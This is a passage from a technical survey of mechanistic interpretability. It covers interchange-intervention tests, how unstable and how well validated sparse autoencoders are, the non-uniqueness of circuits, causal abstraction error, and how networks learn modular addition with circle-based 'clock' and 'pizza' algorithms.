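An experimenter should first choose the class of maps and the number of coordinates to swap, because enlarging either can raise the score. Rotations are the natural class to start with because they can't amplify a difference between inputs. The network may still encode the variable if rotations fail. For example, small recurrent networks can store a symbol as a vector's direction and the symbol's position as the vector's length, and no rotation separates the two. But Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Anyone who then tries a more flexible class should report its scores alongside those for rotations.

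The test inputs should differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could have memorised. For indirect object identification, they should use new names as well as new sentences. It also helps to report results separately for pairs where the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the output, because on the other pairs the output can match the prediction even if the swap has no effect.

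Repeating the test on a network with random weights takes little work. This control should use the same architecture, map class and amount of training data. If the map also scores 100% on the random network, its score on the trained network is no evidence of what that network learned. The control is less useful for measuring how strongly a network uses a variable. The smallest Pythia models had a lower interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) after training than before, so subtracting the random network's score would give a negative number.

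None of these choices rules out an intervention that works through an unrelated pathway, so the plan should include a search for one. Experimenters can plot the learned plane, swap each of its directions separately, and delete it to see whether ordinary performance suffers. They can also train the same class of map to produce an effect that makes no arithmetic sense. If swapping the supposed carry can be made to shift a sum by 3 about as reliably as by 10, the success with 10 is not evidence that the model carries the one.

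## Checking the interpretability methods themselves

Probes and alignment maps have their own training objectives, and a low loss on these can leave as much undetermined as a low loss on the network's objective. Sparse autoencoders are a useful test case because researchers use them to break activations into features that people can understand, their loss is simple, and several groups have tested what it guarantees.

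### The loss of a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a network represents more features than it has neurons, with each feature as a direction in activation space and only a few active at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of numbers, mostly zeros and never negative. Its decoder multiplies each entry $z_j$ by a learned direction $d_j$ of length 1 and adds up the results:

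$$\hat h=b+\sum_j z_jd_j,\qquad L_{\text{SAE}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j\Big].$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active entries. Some newer versions limit the number of active entries directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the $k$ largest.

A low loss guarantees that a few entries can rebuild activations like those in training, but not that the entries match the variables the network computes with. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length text on deep learning theory, points out that without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

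The loss can even be lower for the wrong features. Suppose a language model represents "starts with L" by a direction $g$ and "lion" by a perpendicular direction $s$, so the activation is $g$ for "lake" and $g+s$ for "lion". One dictionary contains $g$ and $s$, and another contains $g$ and the merged direction $(g+s)/\sqrt2$. Both reconstruct the two activations exactly, and both have a penalty of $\lambda$ for "lake". For "lion", the penalty is $2\lambda$ with the true features and $\sqrt2\,\lambda\approx1.41\lambda$ with the merged direction. The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss, even though its "starts with L" entry does not activate on "lion". Researchers have found this pattern, known as feature absorption, in real sparse autoencoders.

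### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the entries of the two autoencoders one to one so that the paired directions were as similar as possible, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

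By this standard, the autoencoders shared 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 entries shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in any one had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched entries had clear meanings, so a single run probably misses features that people would recognise. Autoencoders trained with the penalty in the formula above were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders of that type found over 90% agreement.

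Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, work out when the features should agree. They prove that an autoencoder trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it, as the data grow, under four conditions:

1. Both have the same objective.
2. The loss on the sample approaches the loss on the whole distribution.
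3. Training gets close to the lowest loss.
4. Every autoencoder with the lowest loss has the same features, apart from their order.

The fourth condition assumes uniqueness, which is what is in doubt. The theorem can still help locate a failure, because the same argument implies that if all four conditions held, training runs with two different seeds would agree given enough data. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a failure of the third condition, because the loss has many local minima.

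On Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features have stopped changing.

The instability may matter less than it appears from these percentages. Gerasimov and co-authors, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that seed-dependent features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. If they are right, different runs produce the same subspaces but different directions within them.

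### Known features and random baselines

Agreement between seeds wouldn't prove the features correct either, since every run could learn the same merged direction for "lion". In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and summed about 20 of them for each activation. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of entries and the correct target for how many should be active.

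When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, which limits active entries across a batch, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

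The features in this test were unrealistically independent of one another, though Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder. In an easier test on a toy dataset, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, recovered the true features almost perfectly when the autoencoder had enough entries and a suitable penalty. Autoencoders can therefore recover true features, but how well one reconstructs its input can't show whether it has done so.

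Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers often judge entries by how easy they are to describe. A language model reads passages in which an entry is active and writes a description of the entry. The entry's score depends on how well that description identifies where it is active in other passages. Heap and colleagues applied this test to Pythia models and to copies with random weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models.

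A random network has learned nothing, but it still receives each token as a consistent vector, so an entry can respond to a single token and be easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, while entries from random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The trained models did contain more abstract features, but the usual score did not reflect this difference.

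The best evidence in favour of sparse autoencoders comes from RAVEL, a test in which researchers edit a model's activations by copying selected entries from one city's activations to another's, for example from Tokyo's to Paris's. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. On Gemma 2 2B, a trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.72.

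Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with three partly random ones. The first had fixed random decoder directions, and the second had fixed random encoder directions. In the third, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained (JumpReLU type) | Editing score (BatchTopK type) |
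|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

They conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, but only the partly adjustable baseline does so on these two measures. That baseline isn't very random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target. The properly random baselines are clearly worse at editing, so learned directions do help. Their scores are still high for random directions, partly because the test trains a mask to choose which entries to copy. As with distributed alignment search, a search that optimises the effect of an intervention can succeed with directions that the network doesn't use in that way.

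### Many circuits in one small network

Researchers also explain behaviour by finding a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpreting its parts, for instance as logic gates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this procedure gives a unique answer in networks small enough that they could check every circuit.

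Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. One neuron can have several interpretations. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", but AND if we count only 2 as "on".

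Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. For two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Both algorithms had perfect matches, so a perfect score couldn't distinguish between them.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Many of these circuits may differ only in a superfluous part, but Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

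### Subsets of neurons in language models

Researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons, even though they can't list every circuit in a language model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. This often changed the model's answer to the intermediate one (Simba instead of Scar), while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

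| Model | Questions whose answer changed | Fewest neurons needed, by question | Changed questions with non-overlapping alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1–6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1–8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1–7 | 7 of 8 |

The last column counts questions for which two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, as measured by the margin between its scores for Scar and Simba before the intervention. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4 and for 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory.

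Simple arithmetic may account for much of this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. With a margin of 2, any five neurons change the answer, so two separate groups of five can each change it. With a margin of 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine out of 12 must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases. A group may therefore look indispensable when the model is confident only because its combined effect is too small to split into two subgroups that each change the answer.

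Yavuz also found a group of neurons that passed the usual tests without carrying any information specific to the question. In a smaller Qwen model, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model needed a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and setting them to zero removed it.

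In the same control for the two-step questions, activations from unrelated two-step questions also lowered the margin substantially, so part of the switch to Simba came from disrupting the original answer. The models are small, with at most 11 questions each, and the results apply only to the chosen groups of 12 neurons.

### The same model under different settings

An analyst looking for a circuit has to choose how to rank the components, what to put in place of the ones left out, and how to measure the circuit's performance. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven such choices for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, using only options from published software. Mahale preregistered the analysis plan. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit.

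A fixed rule turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU AI Act, giving the part of the model where most of the circuit lies and how large the circuit is. If a share $p_c$ of the combinations leads to statement $c$, the chance that two random combinations disagree is about

$$1-\sum_c p_c^2.$$

This was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, was that the behaviour is located in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it is located in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

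Some performance measures test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, while others test whether removing it destroys the behaviour. These two kinds of measure can reasonably lead to different circuits. But when Mahale held the measure fixed, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed.

Differences in circuit size caused much of the remaining disagreement. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed on 38.2% of pairs, so the search finds something about the model. The 27.1% is an average across sizes. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all gave the same statement, while at each smaller size between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

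The circuits could still be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, so Mahale compared which examples each got right. Their results matched on 60% of examples, only slightly more than expected by chance for circuits of the same accuracy. The study covers one old model and one task, and a planned repeat on Pythia-160M had not yet been run.

### Systems with known mechanisms

None of these comparisons shows which explanation is correct. To test that, researchers need systems whose mechanism they already know. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses ten, including a simulated gas, a 1970s microprocessor and a transformer whose weights a compiler generated to run a sorting program. For each system, the paper provides a correct explanation and several broken ones, then checks whether more than thirty measures separate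 the correct explanation from the broken ones.

Measures based on interventions were best at identifying broken explanations. Probing, similarity between representations and accuracy at predicting outputs couldn't identify them reliably. Six further tests used errors that show up only under particular interventions or not at all in ordinary behaviour, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected the error in two of them.

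Méloux and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE). It takes the equation that defined causal abstraction in the previous section and averages the difference $D$ between its two sides over random interventions $i$:

$$\mathrm{CAE}=\mathbb{E}_i\Big[D\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)),\,\mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big].$$

Unlike IIA, it can compare intermediate variables as well as the output, and it also disturbs the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Suppose that, according to an explanation, the output copies a variable $a$, but the network outputs $a+b$, and $b$ is zero on every test input. Swapping $a$ gives a perfect IIA score, but disturbing $b$ changes the output, which shows that the explanation is incomplete.

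CAE detected all six errors, and about 30 interventions were enough for most systems. The same people designed both the measure and the tests, so this is weaker evidence than success on someone else's benchmark would be. In one test, disturbing the omitted parts sometimes pushed the system into states it would never normally reach, which made the correct explanation look worse.

Rare errors in an explanation take more interventions to find. Méloux and colleagues tested an explanation of compiled transformers that rank the items in a list of length $\ell$. The explanation was wrong only when the first item was the smallest, which happens with probability $1/\ell$. Catching the error 95% of the time took about $2.5\,\ell$ interventions, and this number depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the network. At the same rate, an error that affects one input in 10,000 would take about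 25,000 interventions to catch.

Applying these results to a large language model requires more caution. The measure takes the explanation and the alignment map as given, so a sufficiently contrived map can still pass. Explanations of language models also usually leave out nearly all of the network, and adding random noise to all the omitted parts would probably disrupt the model even if the explanation were right. The compiled transformers have clean variables by design, which may make them easier to explain than trained ones.

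### When a unique explanation matters

Méloux and colleagues (2025) ask whether a unique explanation of a network is achievable at all. They give an example from physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the same motion and make the same predictions but posit different underlying entities. They also discuss a pragmatic view of interpretability, in which an explanation must be useful, for example for predicting or controlling the network, but need not be unique. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of sparse autoencoders, treating the features as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

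The pragmatic view suits an engineer who wants to edit a fact. Either of two dictionaries is good enough if the edit works on new inputs and leaves other facts unchanged. The view suits a safety inspector less well if the goal is to list every feature of a model and check that none causes deceptive answers, because a single autoencoder can't provide that list if other training runs find interpretable features that it lacks.

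Audits also require that a second analyst reach a compatible conclusion. Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if at least a set share of the defensible settings leads to it. The loosest standard in the study required 80%, but the most common statement reached only 41%.

Explanations that fit the same data equally well can also differ in what an engineer can do with them. In the example of "lake" and "lion", both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly. An engineer might delete the "starts with L" entry to remove information about the first letter. This works on both words with the dictionary of true features, but with the other dictionary it works only on "lake", because the entry was already zero for "lion".

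## A worked case: networks that add numbers modulo a prime

Modular addition is simple enough that researchers have studied it at every level, from theorems about the loss to interventions on trained networks. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$, where $p$ is prime, and has to output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. For $p=7$, the sum $5+4=9$ leaves a remainder of 2. The $p$ possible remainders are the classes, and the network outputs a score for each one.

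### Addition by rotation

If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, they are $360^\circ/7\approx51.4^\circ$ apart, so 5 lies at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. Removing the full turn corresponds to subtracting 7 from 5 + 4 = 9, which also leaves 2.

To turn the angle into scores, give each candidate answer $c$ the score

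$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

with $k=1$. The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the other four candidates score below zero. The number $k$ is the frequency. For $k=2$, consecutive numbers lie 102.9° apart, so the order around the circle becomes 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Adding the scores for $k=1$, 2 and 3 gives the right answer 3 and every other answer $-0.5$.

A network needs several frequencies when the prime is large. For $p=113$, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998, a gap too small to be reliable.

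### What margin maximisation predicts

Nothing in the task mentions circles. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved that a certain small network must nevertheless use them if it separates right from wrong answers as widely as possible. The network has one hidden layer, and each hidden neuron adds

$$(u_a+v_b)^2\,w_c$$

to the score of answer $c$, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are lists of $p$ weights. The margin is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one, on the pair $(a,b)$ where that lead is smallest. Doubling every weight multiplies the margin by eight, so a fair comparison has to fix the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues fix the $L_{2,3}$ norm, which takes the length of each neuron's weight vector, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root.

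With at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, every network with the largest possible margin has two properties:

1. In each neuron, $u$, $v$ and $w$ are cosine waves of one shared frequency, and the phases of $u$ and $v$ add up to the phase of $w$.
2. Every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ occurs in at least one neuron.

The cubes explain the first property. Averaged over all pairs, a neuron's contribution to the lead is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies three wave strengths, one each from $u$, $v$ and $w$. The norm limits the sum of the squared strengths, so a neuron that mixes frequencies contributes less than one with the same norm that uses a single frequency. If the single-frequency neuron contributes 1, a neuron that splits the squared strengths evenly between two frequencies contributes 0.71, because each product falls to $(1/2)^{3/2}\approx0.35$.

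According to an earlier theorem, the margin of the network that minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on this norm approaches the maximum as the penalty shrinks towards zero. The penalty is essential, because perfect accuracy alone doesn't imply Fourier features, even in this network. Morwani and colleagues also construct weights that fit every pair without concentrating on a few frequencies.

The theorem assumes squared activations, no biases, a separate input for each number, training on all $p^2$ pairs, and a global minimum. Most networks trained on this task violate several of these assumptions. They use ReLU, ordinary weight decay, learned embeddings or attention, and they are trained on only some of the pairs. In a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty, Morwani and colleagues found that the strongest frequency typically held about 90% of the power in a neuron's input weights, so the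 first property, one frequency per neuron, nearly held. The second property does not hold for many transformers, which use only a handful of frequencies.

The theorem also leaves open how training reaches this solution. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find Fourier features just because they can solve the task. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons on all pairs for $p=23$, using standard cross-entropy. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. The paper's proofs, mainly for squared activations, show that in each neuron, the frequency that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output phases grows exponentially faster than the rest. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency each neuron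 learns. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses a similar network and predicts that the frequencies appear one after another during training.

### Circles in a transformer

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for $p=113$. The network memorised its training pairs early but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking.

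The trained embeddings placed the numbers on circles of six frequencies, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five. A linear probe could presumably also have read a number's position on the sixth circle, so even this small network has a feature that is decodable but hardly used.

Nanda and colleagues tested the five key frequencies by changing the final scores and the activations of the hidden neurons. They identified ten directions in the hidden layer, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency.

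| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 0.00000012 |
| Delete the ten directions from the hidden layer | 5.27 |

Giving every answer the same probability would give a loss of $\log113\approx4.73$, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. Deleting any single key frequency from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. The hidden-layer result is stronger evidence that the network uses the key frequencies, because editing the final scores shows what they contain, not how the network computed them.

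It was hard to tell from the loss when this mechanism formed. Training and test loss both stayed flat between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Over the same period, deleting the key frequencies hurt performance on the training pairs more and more, so the network was coming to depend on them. Test loss dropped only afterwards, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks didn't grok at all.

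Neural collapse, a theory of how classifiers arrange their classes, predicts that the vectors for $p$ classes end up equally far apart, which takes $p-1$ dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that the two-dimensional circles found in modular addition contradict this. However, the two geometries differ only when a network leaves out some frequencies or uses them unequally. In the example with $p=7$, using all three frequencies at equal strength gives every pair of different numbers the same inner product, $-0.5$, so their vectors are equally far apart in six dimensions, as neural collapse predicts.

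### The clock and the pizza

Circular embeddings don't determine how a network adds. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, so it added the two embeddings together. Both solved the task and had circular embeddings, but their outputs followed different formulas.

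The clock algorithm adds the angles, which requires multiplying coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other:

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y.$$

Attention can do the multiplication. The score of answer $c$ is then the cosine from the start of this section.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle. For $5+4$ with $p=7$, the midpoint is at 231.4°, 0.90 from the centre. For $0+2$, which has the same answer, it is at 51.4°, 0.62 from the centre. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and the midpoints near it form a pair of facing pizza slices. Doubling either angle gives 102.9°, the position of 2. A network can approximate the doubling using $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos2t$, because absolute values are easy to build from ReLU neurons.

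The midpoint's distance from the centre carries over into the scores:

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

The pizza algorithm is therefore less decisive when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. All of these sums have the answer 2:

| Sum | Score of the right answer, clock | Score of the right answer, pizza |
|---|---|---|
| $1+1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $4+5$ | 1.00 | 0.90 |
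| $0+2$ | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| $3+6$ | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues measured this effect by how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. They call the ratio distance irrelevance. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention, whose scores depended mostly on the difference, and 0.85 for the other network.

Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in the two embeddings. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the two responses are the same. In the clock algorithm, the response to $a$ depends on $b$. The average cosine similarity between the responses was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

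They also reduced the embeddings to a single circle. The constant-attention network got only 32.8% of sums right and failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%, because numbers that lie opposite each other on one circle are usually closer on another.

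The frequency deletions of Nanda and colleagues would not have distinguished the two algorithms. The extra factor in the pizza formula averages about 0.64 over all differences $a-b$, so keeping only the waves in $a+b$ would turn a pizza network's scores into smaller copies of clock scores, which still pick the right answer. Their fit to the original scores is more informative, because the clock formula explained 95% of the variance in their network's scores, compared with 75% for the pizza network.

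When Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention grew. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy had circular embeddings by a strict criterion, and the figure was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers that reached the same accuracy. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the paper does not explain their algorithms.

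### One account or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

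A prime has no smaller factors to divide by, but different frequencies can play a similar role. For $p=7$ and frequency 1, a neuron centred on the answer 2 might respond to 1, 2 and 3. At frequency 2, the neighbours of 2 are 5 and 6, so the corresponding neuron responds to 5, 2 and 6, and 2 is the only answer that both neurons respond to.

This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose the scores are sums of $m$ cosines with random frequencies. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ if

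$$m>\frac{2\log p-2\log(2-2\rho)}{\log(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $p=113$, $\rho=0.95$ and $\delta=0.1$, the right side is 5.7, so six frequencies are enough. Nanda and colleagues found five. McCracken and colleagues confirmed that, in networks with learned embeddings, the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use all the frequencies, as in the theorem of Morwani and colleagues. Adding learned embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

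To compare neurons of different frequencies, they first renumber the inputs so that every frequency becomes 1. Without this step, a standard similarity score would not show the resemblance. The circles for frequencies 1 and 2 have no linear relation, so their canonical correlations are all zero, although a network that uses one may add in exactly the same way as a network that uses the other.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with some of the same authors, makes the stronger claim that the clock circuit doesn't occur naturally in practice. The researchers re-examined models that Zhong and colleagues had released, looking at the inputs to hidden-layer neurons that share a frequency. In both the clock and the pizza model, two directions explained over 99% of the variance in these inputs, and the points filled the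 disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm predicts. A network that receives the two embeddings side by side, instead of added or combined by attention, formed a torus in four dimensions.

The shared disc is good evidence that both kinds of transformer begin by adding the embeddings, but it doesn't explain why distance irrelevance was so much higher with ordinary attention. The networks may share this first step and differ in how far later steps cancel the effect of distance, which would fit both results. Whether they would then be using one algorithm or two depends on how detailed a description we use. This is a milder form of the problem that several explanations can fit one network.

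### What an encoding allows

All of this assumes that the network can represent the sum in the first place. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, study a model in which anyone can check this by hand. It receives $a$ and $b$ as points $x=\omega^a$ and $y=\omega^b$ on the unit circle of the complex plane, with $\omega=e^{2\pi i/p}$. Each hidden neuron raises a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ to a fixed power $k$. For $k=2$, two neurons are enough for addition:

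$$\frac{(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2}{4}=xy=\omega^{a+b}.$$

For $k=3$, every term in the output has the form $x^3$, $x^2y$, $xy^2$ or $y^3$, so the model can't produce $xy$ however many neurons it has. Its lowest possible squared error over all pairs is 1, which it gets by outputting zero. In general, for small non-negative $m$ and $n$, the model can represent $ma+nb$ only if $m+n=k$.

The outcome of training matched this rule in 584 of 585 runs. The proof rules out success in 510 of the 585, so only the other 75 are an informative test of training. Training succeeded in 74 of those, and the one that failed succeeded after longer training.

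When Kam and colleagues let the model learn its own encoding, it solved 38 of 39 tasks at every power they tried. Only multiplication, $ab$, remained impossible. A failure with a fixed encoding may therefore be due more to the encoding than to the task.

Ordinary networks can fail for other reasons. Kam and colleagues also trained a ReLU network on addition with a narrow layer after the input. With one or two dimensions in that layer, the network couldn't fit its training pairs. With four or eight, it memorised them but didn't generalise within 50,000 steps, even though four dimensions can hold both numbers' positions on a circle. With 16 or more, it generalised.

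### Other operations and language models

A circle that suits addition has the wrong order for multiplication. For $p=7$, the powers of 3 run through the non-zero numbers in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and multiplying two numbers adds their positions in this list. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) tested grokked embeddings and transformers as starting points for addition, subtraction and multiplication. It also found that the best sign of progress in training is concentration on a few frequencies for addition, but a bias towards either sines or cosines for multiplication.

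An explanation of one network doesn't always apply to another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis of modular addition to other groups, such as the ways of reordering a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and co-authors later examined networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different algorithm.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that GPT-J and two other language models represent numbers on helices, which combine circles with a straight line, and add them with the clock algorithm. At some layers, a helix for $a+b$ with nine parameters fitted the activations better than 27 principal components. This is good evidence that the models represent the answer on a helix. It is weaker evidence that they compute the answer with the clock algorithm, because the pizza algorithm also ends with sines and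 cosines of $a+b$.

Modular addition is much easier to study than language. For $p=113$ there are only 12,769 input pairs, so an experimenter can run the network on every one, which is impossible with text. Each pair has one right answer, so the loss can approach zero. Adding 1 to $a$ always moves the answer by one place, so the symmetry is exact, while the symmetry behind the circle of months is only approximate in real text. Researchers also know in advance which variables a sensible algorithm would use. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis still took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits on harder tasks.

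### The claims and the evidence

| Claim | Evidence on this task | Still unshown |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss | Nanda and colleagues measured a loss of 0.00000024 on pairs not used in training | The loss doesn't identify the algorithm |
| Predicted geometry | Morwani and colleagues proved that the largest margin requires single-frequency neurons; He and colleagues analysed how training selects the frequencies | A proof for transformers with learned embeddings, ordinary weight decay and partial data, and a reason why they use few frequencies |
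| Measured geometry | Circular embeddings in many networks; the same disc in the clock and pizza models that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined | How the non-circular networks of Zhong and colleagues add |
| Transfer | Networks generalise to unseen pairs; researchers have reused trained parts for other modular operations | Whether the circles help outside modular arithmetic |
| Use | Deleting ten directions from the hidden layer made the network of Nanda and colleagues worse than guessing | How the network combines the two numbers, which interchange interventions could test |
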